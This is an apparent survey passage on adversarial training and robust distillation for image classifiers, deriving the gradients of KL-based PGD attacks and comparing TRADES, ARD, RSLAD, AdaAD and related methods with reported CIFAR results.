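When the target is the model's own prediction, a PGD search that starts from the clean picture never moves. Let $q=S(x)$, held constant, and write $D(\delta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,S(x+\delta))$. As with any fixed target, the gradient is $J^{\top}(p-q)$, where $p$ is the prediction on the perturbed picture. At $\delta=0$, $p=q$, so the gradient is zero for every picture and every network. The loss is at its minimum there, because KL divergence is zero when the predictions match and can't be negative.

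The second derivative shows how the loss rises from there. Differentiating $J^{\top}(p-q)$ gives one term that contains $p-q$, which vanishes at $\delta=0$, and one that contains the derivative of $p$. For the softmax function, the derivative of $p_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ if $i=j$ and $-p_ip_j$ otherwise. Therefore

$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^{\top}\big)J .$$

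$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to the pixels. Its meaning is clearer in terms of the logits. If the perturbation changes them by $u=J\delta$, then

$$\delta^{\top}F\delta=\sum_i q_i\,(u_i-\bar u)^2,\qquad \bar u=\sum_i q_i u_i ,$$

which is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities. Raising all the logits equally has no effect, and the loss grows when the logits of probable classes move apart.

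The student in the earlier example gives a cat picture 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.1 deer. Raising the "dog" logit by 1 produces a variance of 0.21, so the approximate loss is 0.105, and the exact loss is 0.116. Lowering the same logit by 1 gives an exact loss of 0.090, but the approximate loss is still 0.105 because the approximation has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. It therefore can't distinguish the first change, which lowers the probability of "cat", from the second, which raises it. An attack on the true label doesn't have this ambiguity, because its gradient at the clean picture, $J^{\top}(q-e_y)$, generally isn't zero and following it lowers the probability of the true class.

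Reversing the two arguments of the KL divergence leaves $F$ unchanged, so their order only starts to matter further from the clean picture.

### Power iteration and random starts

Under a Euclidean budget, the approximate loss is largest along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues find it by power iteration, which starts with a random direction $d$, then repeatedly multiplies it by $F$ and rescales the result to length 1. On CIFAR-10 the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but the program doesn't have to build it. Because the gradient is zero at the clean picture, the gradient at a tiny displacement $\xi d$ is approximately $\xi Fd$, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi=10^{-6}$ and found that a single iteration was enough. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) used the same approach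 in an earlier version of the method.

TRADES instead adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the pixels and then runs ordinary PGD. The two remedies begin similarly, because the gradient at a small random displacement $\delta_0$ is about $F\delta_0$, so the first PGD step amounts to one round of power iteration followed by taking the sign. Later PGD steps recompute the gradient at each new point, so they don't rely on the quadratic approximation.

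Neither remedy determines which of the two opposite directions the search takes. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, point out that an eigenvector can point either way along its line. Their attack tries one direction and switches to the other if the loss on the given label hasn't risen, so the attack still needs the label to choose a direction. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, compute the same eigenvector from a matrix with one row per class (ten on CIFAR-10). Their algorithm takes one full step along the eigenvector's signs without checking whether the loss has risen.

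A two-class example shows why the direction matters. Suppose that the student's logit for the right class is 3 higher than for the wrong one, that this lead depends linearly on the pixels, and that a perturbation within the budget can change it by up to 2. The KL divergence from the clean prediction reaches its true maximum, 0.170, when the lead falls to 1, and is only 0.053 when the lead rises to 5. But if the random start raises the lead slightly, gradient ascent keeps raising it to 5, where the student is more confident in the right answer than before. This happens for half of all random starts in this example, though the share will differ in real networks because they aren't linear. Restarting the search several times and keeping the result with the highest loss would help, but would take more computation.

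### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting the robust error, which is the share of inputs for which some allowed change gives a wrong answer. There are two ways for an input to fail. The classifier may get it wrong even when clean, or it may get the clean input right while an allowed change can carry the input across the boundary between classes. The robust error is therefore the sum of a natural error and a boundary error:

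$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error depends on the true label. The boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so a wrong answer after the attack means that the prediction has changed, and detecting a change requires no label.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error. Zhang and colleagues divide a line into intervals of length $\varepsilon$ whose classes alternate. A classifier with no natural error has a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts the same class has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

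Since neither error has a useful gradient, TRADES minimises a smooth loss for each:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

(Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.) The true label appears only in the first term, which uses the clean image, and neither the attack nor the robustness term depends on it. Unlike in virtual adversarial training, the weight update can change both predictions in the KL term, so it also pulls the clean prediction towards the attacked one.

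This step of the derivation is inexact because the boundary error counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean, while the KL term covers every input. If the model classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, the KL term is lowest when the model also predicts "dog" under attack, and only the cross-entropy term corrects the mistake.

A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 87.01% to 81.72%, and raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% to 50.64%. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta=6$ for a larger network, and this is still a common setting. For example, *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses it for its TRADES baseline.

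### Gradient masking in TRADES

Robust accuracies for TRADES need a check with a strong attack, because the method sometimes produces gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with $\beta=3$. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these accuracies:

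| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should not normally beat PGD by 16 points. It does so on the unstable network, which is strong evidence that the gradients give PGD poor search directions. Anyone who chose between the two networks by clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD would pick the wrong one.

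Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256 on CIFAR-100, all ten runs were unstable at $\beta=1$, seven of ten at $\beta=3$ and none at $\beta=6$. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable at $\beta=1$ and none were at the higher values. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. The usual setting of $\beta=6$ on CIFAR-10 is therefore fairly safe, but a low $\beta$ is risky on a dataset with many classes.

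In some epochs of unstable training, the network classified attacked training pictures better than clean ones, as in label leaking. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because the attack increases the difference between two predictions of the same network while the update reduces it, so training can settle where gradients no longer lead to large differences. An attack in the wrong direction, as in the two-class example above, may also contribute by making a picture easier to classify.

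To remedy the instability, Li and colleagues measure during validation how far the attack is from converging. When it converges badly, they add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. For unstable seeds, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs.

These experiments vary the settings of TRADES but not the target of its attack, so they can't separate the effect of the KL attack from the effect of the KL term in the weight update.

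### Changing only the inner loss

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) separated the attack from the weight update by combining two updates with three attacks. The standard update lowers cross-entropy with the true label on the attacked picture, and the TRADES update lowers the loss given above. The attack maximises either cross-entropy with the true label, KL divergence from the model's own clean prediction, or the margin (the highest wrong logit minus the true label's logit).

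All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps of 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues selected the checkpoint of each network that was most robust on a separate validation set, which limits the effect of robust overfitting. In the table, "PGD" is a 40-step attack on the margin, and "strong" combines the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. The "extra data" columns give results for networks trained with 500,000 additional images that had no human labels.

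| Update | Attack loss | Clean | Clean, extra data | PGD | PGD, extra data | Strong | Strong, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 90.93% | 53.87% | 61.46% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Standard | KL | 88.21% | 91.86% | 50.67% | 59.49% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12% | 90.01% | 54.72% | 61.53% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 89.12% | 54.19% | 61.25% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
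| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 88.36% | 53.85% | 61.11% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 86.88% | 54.47% | 61.37% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

With the standard update, replacing the true label with the model's own prediction raised clean accuracy by 3.36 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.27 points. Ten networks trained with cross-entropy varied by about 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 in clean accuracy, so the loss of robustness is much larger than chance would explain. Extra data made both differences smaller but didn't reverse them.

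The loss probably has two causes. The KL attack can make the student more confident in the right answer, as in the two-class example. It also pushes a misclassified picture away from the wrong class and possibly towards the right one, so a cat mistaken for a dog may become a clearer cat. In both cases the student trains on an easier picture than the true-label attack would have produced. Easier training pictures tend to favour clean accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues' tests with larger training budgets broadly fit this.

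With the TRADES update, the choice of attack matters much less. The cross-entropy attack gives 0.85 points higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone, and the KL attack gives 0.47 points higher with extra data. Each figure comes from the better of only two networks, and the second difference is less than twice the usual variation between runs, so neither attack is clearly better. This is a little surprising, because the KL attack maximizes the same quantity that the TRADES update reduces. Clean accuracy was lower with the KL attack in both settings, by 0.27 and 0.76 points. Attacking the model's own prediction therefore doesn't always raise clean accuracy, and its effect depends on the loss in the weight update.

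The margin rows show gradient masking. With the standard update, the margin attack appears best under PGD, at 54.72%, but the strong attacks reduce accuracy by 5.93 points, or by 6.35 points with extra data. The corresponding drops are about 3 points for cross-entropy and only 2.14 and 2.60 points for KL. So on CIFAR-10, attacking the model's own prediction did not by itself cause unusual masking, which makes the KL term in the update a more likely source of the trouble that Li and colleagues found. The margin result may not apply to Robey and colleagues' margin attack, which runs a separate search for each wrong class.

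Wei and colleagues report a much larger benefit from attacking both targets at once. Their attack maximises the sum of cross-entropy with the true label and KL divergence from the clean prediction. The gradient weights for the two losses add up to

$$(p-e_y)+(p-q)=2\Big(p-\frac{e_y+q}{2}\Big),$$

so this is the same attack as one on a label that is half true label and half own prediction. The gradient at the clean picture is no longer zero, and the search has a direction from the start. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.37% with cross-entropy, 64.93% with KL and 70.15% with the sum.

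However, the comparison doesn't isolate the attack target, because the weight updates also differ. The KL figure is for TRADES, which has its own update, while the network with the combined attack learns from true labels on clean and attacked pictures together. Wei and colleagues trained with a limit of 8/255 per pixel but ran AutoAttack with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the change, so their figures aren't comparable with Gowal and colleagues'.

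### Averaged copies of the student

A model can also learn from a copy of itself whose weights are a running average of its own during training, and so change more slowly. Gowal and colleagues use this averaged model only for testing, where it adds 1.41 points of robust accuracy, so its predictions aren't used in the attack or the update. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) uses the averaged model as a teacher for the student. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) takes soft labels from this averaged model and gives them more weight as training goes on.

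A method can use such a teacher in the weight update without using it in the attack. Lee and Chung trained students by ARD, whose attack uses the true label, and their teacher was a saved copy of the same architecture. If the averaged copy $T$ supplies the attack target, the gradient at the clean picture is $J^{\top}(S(x)-T(x))$. This is small when the two models agree but generally not zero, so the search no longer needs a random start to give it a direction. The averaged copy then acts as a fixed teacher target that stays close to the student.

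## Attacking a teacher's fixed prediction on the clean input

A separate teacher can be larger and more robust than any copy of the student, and the attack can use its prediction on the clean input as the label. Zi and colleagues introduced this method as Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), where a "robust soft label" is the output of an adversarially trained model. They saw TRADES as distillation in which the model is its own teacher, and credited its advantage over standard adversarial training to robust soft labels. ARD uses a better teacher but keeps the true label in its attack, while RSLAD uses the teacher's label in both the attack and the weight update.

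### The RSLAD algorithm

For each batch of pictures, training goes through four steps.

1. Run the teacher once on the clean pictures and store its prediction $T(x)$ as a constant.
2. Add a random change of about 0.001 to the pixel values.
3. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 that increase $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$, where $x'$ is the perturbed picture, and project back into the budget of 8/255 after each step.
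4. Update the student's weights to lower

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big).$$

Zi and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and found that robust accuracy rose quickly until the two terms had equal weight, then changed little. It was highest at $\alpha=5/6$, where the term for the attacked image has five times the weight of the other term.

Neither loss uses true labels, although the teacher learned from them in its own training. RSLAD runs the teacher no more often than ARD does, because it uses the same stored prediction for both the search and the update.

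The gradient weights of this attack split into two parts:

$$S(x')-T(x)=\big(S(x')-S(x)\big)+\big(S(x)-T(x)\big).$$

The first part is the TRADES attack. The second part stays constant during the search and pushes the student further in the direction it already differs from the teacher. This second part shrinks over training as the first term of the weight update pulls $S(x)$ towards $T(x)$, so the RSLAD attack becomes more like the TRADES attack as the student matches the teacher better on clean images.

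In the two-class example, the soft-label loss was lowest where the student matched the teacher. Melis and colleagues prove the general rule that the loss on the attacked picture is lowest when, for any two classes $i$ and $j$, the student's logit for $i$ exceeds its logit for $j$ by $\log(T_i/T_j)$. For the soft label 0.70 cat, 0.10 dog, 0.20 deer, the loss is lowest when the "cat" logit is 1.95 above "dog" and 1.25 above "deer".

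Suppose the teacher classifies the clean picture correctly, and its true-class logit exceeds the next-highest logit by $m$. If every student logit on the attacked picture is within $m/2$ of the teacher's corresponding logit on the clean picture, the student is also correct. In the example, $m$ is 1.25, so each logit may be off by up to 0.62. This condition depends only on the teacher's clean prediction, so in principle even a teacher with no robustness would suffice, as long as the student could match that prediction on every perturbed picture within the budget.

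For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Zi and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 teacher trained with TRADES, whose accuracy was 84.92% on clean inputs and 53.08% under AutoAttack. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 student trained with each method for 300 epochs (passes through the training set). "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a PGD attack, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

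| Method | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| TRADES | 82.06% | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% | 48.72% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

RSLAD shows almost no robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy drops 0.17 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 0.98 for ARD and 3.74 for standard adversarial training. It also shows no sign of gradient masking. Zi and colleagues measured the RSLAD student's accuracy at 57.90% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and 54.24% under 20-step PGD, which does. RSLAD doesn't depend on a TRADES teacher either. With a teacher trained by standard adversarial training plus weight perturbation, the student reached 51.62% under AutoAttack.

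### Separating the attack from the update

RSLAD differs from ARD in both its attack and its weight update, so the 1.79-point lead in robust accuracy could come from either. Zi and colleagues tested all four combinations of attack and update with the same student, teacher and number of epochs.

| Attack target | Weight update | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | ARD | 84.40% | 52.36% | 49.70% |
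| Teacher's clean prediction | ARD | 84.70% | 52.99% | 50.35% |
| True label | RSLAD | 84.44% | 53.10% | 49.94% |
| Teacher's clean prediction | RSLAD | 83.38% | 54.24% | 51.49% |

Replacing the true label in the attack with the teacher's fixed prediction adds 0.65 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack with ARD's update and 1.55 points with RSLAD's. This is the most direct evidence on the value of a fixed teacher target. The attack target accounts for about a third of the total gain from changing both the target and the update if the target is changed first, and almost nine-tenths if the update is changed first.

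With ARD's update, the soft target raises clean accuracy by 0.30 points and also improves robustness. With RSLAD's update, it improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 1.06 points. This second result is the opposite of what Gowal and colleagues saw when they replaced the true label with the model's own prediction under the standard update.

Zi and colleagues conclude that the attack matters more than the update. This holds under AutoAttack, where changing only the attack adds 0.65 points and changing only the update adds 0.24. Under 20-step PGD, however, changing the update adds more, 0.74 points compared with 0.63 for the attack. Each figure also appears to come from a single network. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy varied by about 0.23 points between runs. If the variation is similar here, 1.55 points is far more than chance would produce, 0.65 is probably a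 real effect, and 0.24 could easily be noise.

The two changes may work better together because only the full RSLAD method searches for the maximum of the same loss that the update then lowers. This makes training a proper min-max problem of the kind that Danskin's theorem covers. The explanation is plausible but can't be a general rule, because TRADES also has a matching attack and update, and Gowal and colleagues found no clear benefit from the match.

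It is also unclear how RSLAD's update differs from ARD's. Zi and colleagues say they followed ARD's original settings. If those include $\alpha=1$, which Goldblum and colleagues mostly used, ARD's update already used no true labels, and RSLAD's differs only in its temperature and its extra term for the clean image.

### Why softness alone is not enough

A soft target might help simply because it is less extreme than a hard label. To test this, Zi and colleagues kept the RSLAD algorithm but replaced the robust teacher's labels with either smoothed labels or labels from an ordinary teacher, trained without attacks. Label smoothing takes a fixed amount of probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others. The first row of the table repeats standard adversarial training for 300 epochs, for comparison.

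| Labels | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (standard training) | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| Smoothed labels | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

In Zi and colleagues' results, smoothed labels are about 3 points better than hard labels at both checkpoints, which seems to contradict their statement that smoothed labels can't improve robustness. RSLAD's extra clean term may explain part of this gain. Smoothed labels are still 3.61 points below the robust teacher's labels at the best checkpoint and 7.40 below at the last, so softening the labels gives some of the benefit but does little to prevent robust overfitting.

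Smoothed labels contain no information about the individual picture. Suppose a robust teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on a clear picture and 0.50 on a blurred one, and the student gives 0.80 on both. An attack on the teacher's labels lowers "cat" on the clear picture, with a weight of 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, and raises it on the blurred one, with a weight of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A smoothed label of 0.70 gives a weight of 0.10 on both, so the attack makes the student more confident even on the clear picture, where the teacher's label would have produced a useful adversarial example. The smoothed label also gives every wrong class the same probability.

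An ordinary teacher's labels carry information about each picture, but they are close to hard labels and give similar results, 1.86 points lower at the best checkpoint and 1.09 points higher at the end. The condition from Melis and colleagues suggests why a robust teacher does better. A student gains robustness by matching the teacher's clean prediction on every allowed perturbation, and an ordinary teacher is often very confident on pictures that a small change could carry across a class boundary. A small student probably can't reproduce that confidence on every perturbation in the budget. A robust teacher has learned to keep its predictions stable under attack, so it is less confident on such pictures and easier for the student to match.

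The test changes the labels in the attack and the update together, so it doesn't show whether a robust label matters more in the attack or in the update. But an ordinary teacher's labels can reduce robustness even when only the update uses them. In Goldblum and colleagues' ARD experiments, where the attack always used the true label, a student with an ordinary teacher was 2.29 points less robust than one with no teacher.

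### Later comparisons of RSLAD and ARD

Several groups have since trained their own students with both methods, usually as baselines for a new method. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) proposes an extra loss that makes the student's input gradients resemble the teacher's. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CGARD, which searches for a second perturbed image on which the teacher does well. Lee and Chung compare the methods with several teachers. The students in the table are ResNet-18s, except on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, where the student is the similar PreActResNet-18. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

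| Source | Dataset | Clean, ARD | Clean, RSLAD | AutoAttack, ARD | AutoAttack, RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 85.04% | 83.59% | 49.49% | 52.13% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 83.29% | 82.98% | 50.01% | 51.49% |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10, first teacher | 85.57% | 84.12% | 48.78% | 50.58% |
| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10, second teacher | 84.63% | 84.28% | 41.66% | 44.42% |
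| Lee and Chung | CIFAR-10, third teacher | 84.39% | 83.83% | 40.79% | 40.57% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 61.34% | 60.01% | 25.74% | 26.94% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 58.44% | 56.55% | 26.42% | 28.00% |
| Lee and colleagues | SVHN | 92.32% | 90.52% | 48.24% | 48.41% |
| Lee and Chung | Tiny-ImageNet | 55.69% | 53.18% | 19.90% | 21.42% |

RSLAD is more robust in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points, but has lower clean accuracy in all nine. That loss depends on the student, though. With a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that RSLAD had higher clean accuracy (83.11% against 81.80%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack (50.28% against 48.67%).

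The choice of teacher can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Lee and Chung's second and third teachers are among the most robust public models, with 73.71% and 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their students are less robust than a ResNet-18 trained by TRADES without a teacher, which reached 46.46%. Both teachers are very confident, so attacking their labels is much like attacking the true label. That would explain why RSLAD and ARD perform almost equally with the third teacher, but not why RSLAD's largest lead in the table is with the second teacher.

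These comparisons change both the attack and the update, so they confirm that RSLAD usually produces more robust students than ARD but not that its attack target is the reason. An experiment by Melis and colleagues comes closer to isolating the target. They trained small seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10, each with a robust teacher of the same architecture. One method minimized only $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x'))$ and appears to have used the true label in its attack. The other was RSLAD, which uses the teacher's prediction on the clean image in its attack and adds a loss term for the clean image with a weight of one-sixth. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, RSLAD raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.64% to 42.38% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.08% to 76.47%. With a budget of 2/255, it lowered robust accuracy from 73.62% to 73.32% and clean accuracy from 88.64% to 87.88%. The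 fixed teacher target therefore has at most a small benefit here, and none at the smaller budget.

The same experiment shows that a robust teacher doesn't replace the attack during training. A student trained only to match the teacher on clean images had 81.32% clean accuracy but just 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. So the 38.21% robust accuracy that Goldblum and colleagues reported for plain distillation from a robust teacher doesn't hold in general, although they used a weaker test attack and a different student.

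### Teachers that don't supply a soft attack target

A method can use a teacher's soft labels throughout its weight update and still attack the true label. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a student on the average of the teacher's predictions on the clean and attacked pictures. They choose the perturbations with Dice Projected Gradient Descent (DPGD), as they call it, whose loss compares the student's prediction with the true label. DARD therefore has the same attack target as ARD.

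DPGD adapts an attack on image segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel. It divides the loss into a part for correct predictions, with weight $1-\lambda$, and a part for wrong ones, with weight $\lambda=(t-1)/2T$ at step $t$ of $T$. In segmentation, this shifts the attack between pixels of the same picture, but in classification each picture has only one prediction, so the weight multiplies the whole gradient for that picture. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so the weighting has almost no effect after the first step. At the first step, $\lambda$ is zero, so pictures that the student already misclassifies don't move. Any real difference from ordinary PGD must come from DPGD's other change, a loss based on the Dice score, which measures overlap.

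On CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained by DARD reaches 83.56% clean accuracy and 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.01% and 45.78% for ARD. Both methods attack the true label, so the 1.97-point gain under AutoAttack comes from DARD's new attack loss, the averaged labels it uses in the update, or both. This gain is about as large as RSLAD's lead over ARD, so a gain of this size doesn't require a soft attack target.

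Certified training with distillation also keeps the true label in its attack. Certified training aims at networks for which a program can prove that no allowed change alters the answer. The usual tool is interval bound propagation, which passes a range for each pixel value through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the worst output that those ranges allow. The ranges become too wide on the way, so the result overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas PGD underestimates it. AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues propose, combines the two:

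$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy with the true label for that worst output. Melis and colleagues describe the attack as PGD against the student. They define the search with the true label, and in their comparison of distillation methods they single out RSLAD as the one that attacks soft labels, so AD-CERT's target is almost certainly the true label.

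On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, AD-CERT has 53.69% clean accuracy, and a verifier can prove 35.84% of the test images robust. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered the certified share by about half a point and accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.69% to 36.34%. These drops are far smaller than the 8.62-point difference in Zi and colleagues' test of label types. The interval term probably provides much of the robustness, and the teacher's label affects only the update.

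Melis and colleagues also replaced the distillation term in AD-CERT with RSLAD's loss. This lowered the certified share by 0.6 points on average over three settings and raised clean accuracy by 0.38 points. They attribute the drop to the added clean term, so the comparison provides little evidence about the attack target.

### A guide that is still learning

The teacher in RSLAD has finished its training before the student starts. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead train the two networks together. A "guide" learns from clean pictures and true labels, while the "target model" (the student) learns from attacked pictures. For each clean picture, the guide's most probable class becomes a hard label for the student. The student's update uses this label in place of the true one, and so does the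 attack in one version of the method:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{onehot}(G(x)),\,S(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $G$ is the guide. The target stays constant during each search but can change from one epoch to the next. It contains no soft information, because the conversion to a hard label discards every probability except the largest. Whenever the guide is right, the attack is exactly the true-label attack.

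The two attacks therefore differ mainly early in training, when the guide makes many mistakes. On pictures the guide gets wrong, the attack may push the student towards the right class, and the update then trains the student on the guide's wrong answer. Liu and colleagues say this makes training go from weak to strong, which should reduce robust overfitting. By the end, the guide should classify nearly all the training pictures correctly, since an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% even on CIFAR-10 test pictures.

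Using the guide's label in the attack raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy in both CIFAR-10 comparisons that Liu and colleagues report under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-34-10 student, a ResNet-18 guide and additional perturbations of the weights, robust accuracy rose from 54.10% to 55.30% and clean accuracy fell from 88.41% to 86.21%. With a ResNet-18 student and a method that gives more weight to pictures near a class boundary, robust accuracy rose from 49.00% to 49.90% and clean accuracy fell from 83.71% to 82.30%. However, for the versions without the guide's label in the attack, their algorithm lists only an "adversarial attack" and doesn't name its target. If that attack used the model's own prediction, as TRADES does, part of the gain could come from the guide's label being the true label for most of training.

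## Searching for the input where teacher and student disagree most

The targets described so far stay constant while PGD runs. In *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead let the target change as PGD perturbs the picture. Their method, AdaAD, finds the perturbed picture on which the teacher and student disagree most, then trains the student to match the teacher on that picture.

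Ideally, the student would match the teacher at every point within the budget around every picture. With $D$ for the distance between two predictions, that means minimising

$$\int\!\!\int D\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x+\delta)\big)\,d\delta\,dx .$$

Nobody can compute the integral over $\delta$ when a picture has 3,072 pixel values, so Huang and colleagues replace it with the largest distance within the budget. An average can't exceed the maximum, so if the largest distance is small, the average is small too. With KL divergence as the distance, the problem becomes

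$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Huang and colleagues put the student first. The attack and the weight update use the same loss, and neither uses the true label. The full method can also include a term for the clean image, but they set its weight to zero in their experiments.

Data-free distillation, which compresses a model whose training pictures are no longer available, already used the search for disagreement in 2019, before AdaAD. A generator network produces artificial pictures on which the student and the teacher disagree, and the student learns the teacher's answers to them. This search has no clean picture to start from and no perturbation budget, so it is a way to find informative training data rather than an attack.

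### The gradient through the teacher

Let $p=S(x')$ and $q=T(x')$ be the two predictions on the perturbed picture, and let $J_S$ and $J_T$ be the Jacobians of the two networks. Moving a pixel now changes the KL divergence through both models. The student's contribution is $J_S^{\top}(p-q)$, as with a fixed target. The teacher's contribution follows from the formula for the reversed KL divergence given earlier, with the two models exchanged. Together they give

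$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=J_S^{\top}(p-q)+J_T^{\top}r,\qquad r_i=q_i\Big(\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big).$$

The weight $r_i$ is positive when the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is above its average, which is the KL divergence. The teacher term therefore pushes the teacher further towards the classes to which it already assigns more probability than the student does, while the student term pushes the student away from them.

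In the earlier example, the student gives cat, dog and deer the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. Suppose these are the current predictions on the perturbed picture.

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student weights, $p-q$ | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Teacher weights, $r$ | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sum | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The sum applies to a pixel that changes the same logit by the same amount in both networks. If increasing such a pixel raises the "deer" logit, an attack on a fixed target decreases the pixel, because making "deer" less likely takes the student further from the teacher. AdaAD increases the pixel, though only just, because the teacher's prediction also changes with it. Pixels that affect both models alike do little to separate them, so the search depends more on pixels that affect them differently.

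This is easiest to see when the student already matches the teacher on the clean picture. Both terms of the gradient are then zero, so the search needs a random start, as in TRADES. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}(J_S-J_T)^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(q)-qq^{\top}\big)(J_S-J_T)\,\delta .$$

This is the earlier formula for the own-prediction target, with $J_S-J_T$ in place of $J$. To reduce the loss to zero under TRADES, the student's prediction must not change with the pixels at all, while under AdaAD it must change in the same way as the teacher's. Huang and colleagues argue that other methods lose clean accuracy because they require a constant prediction.

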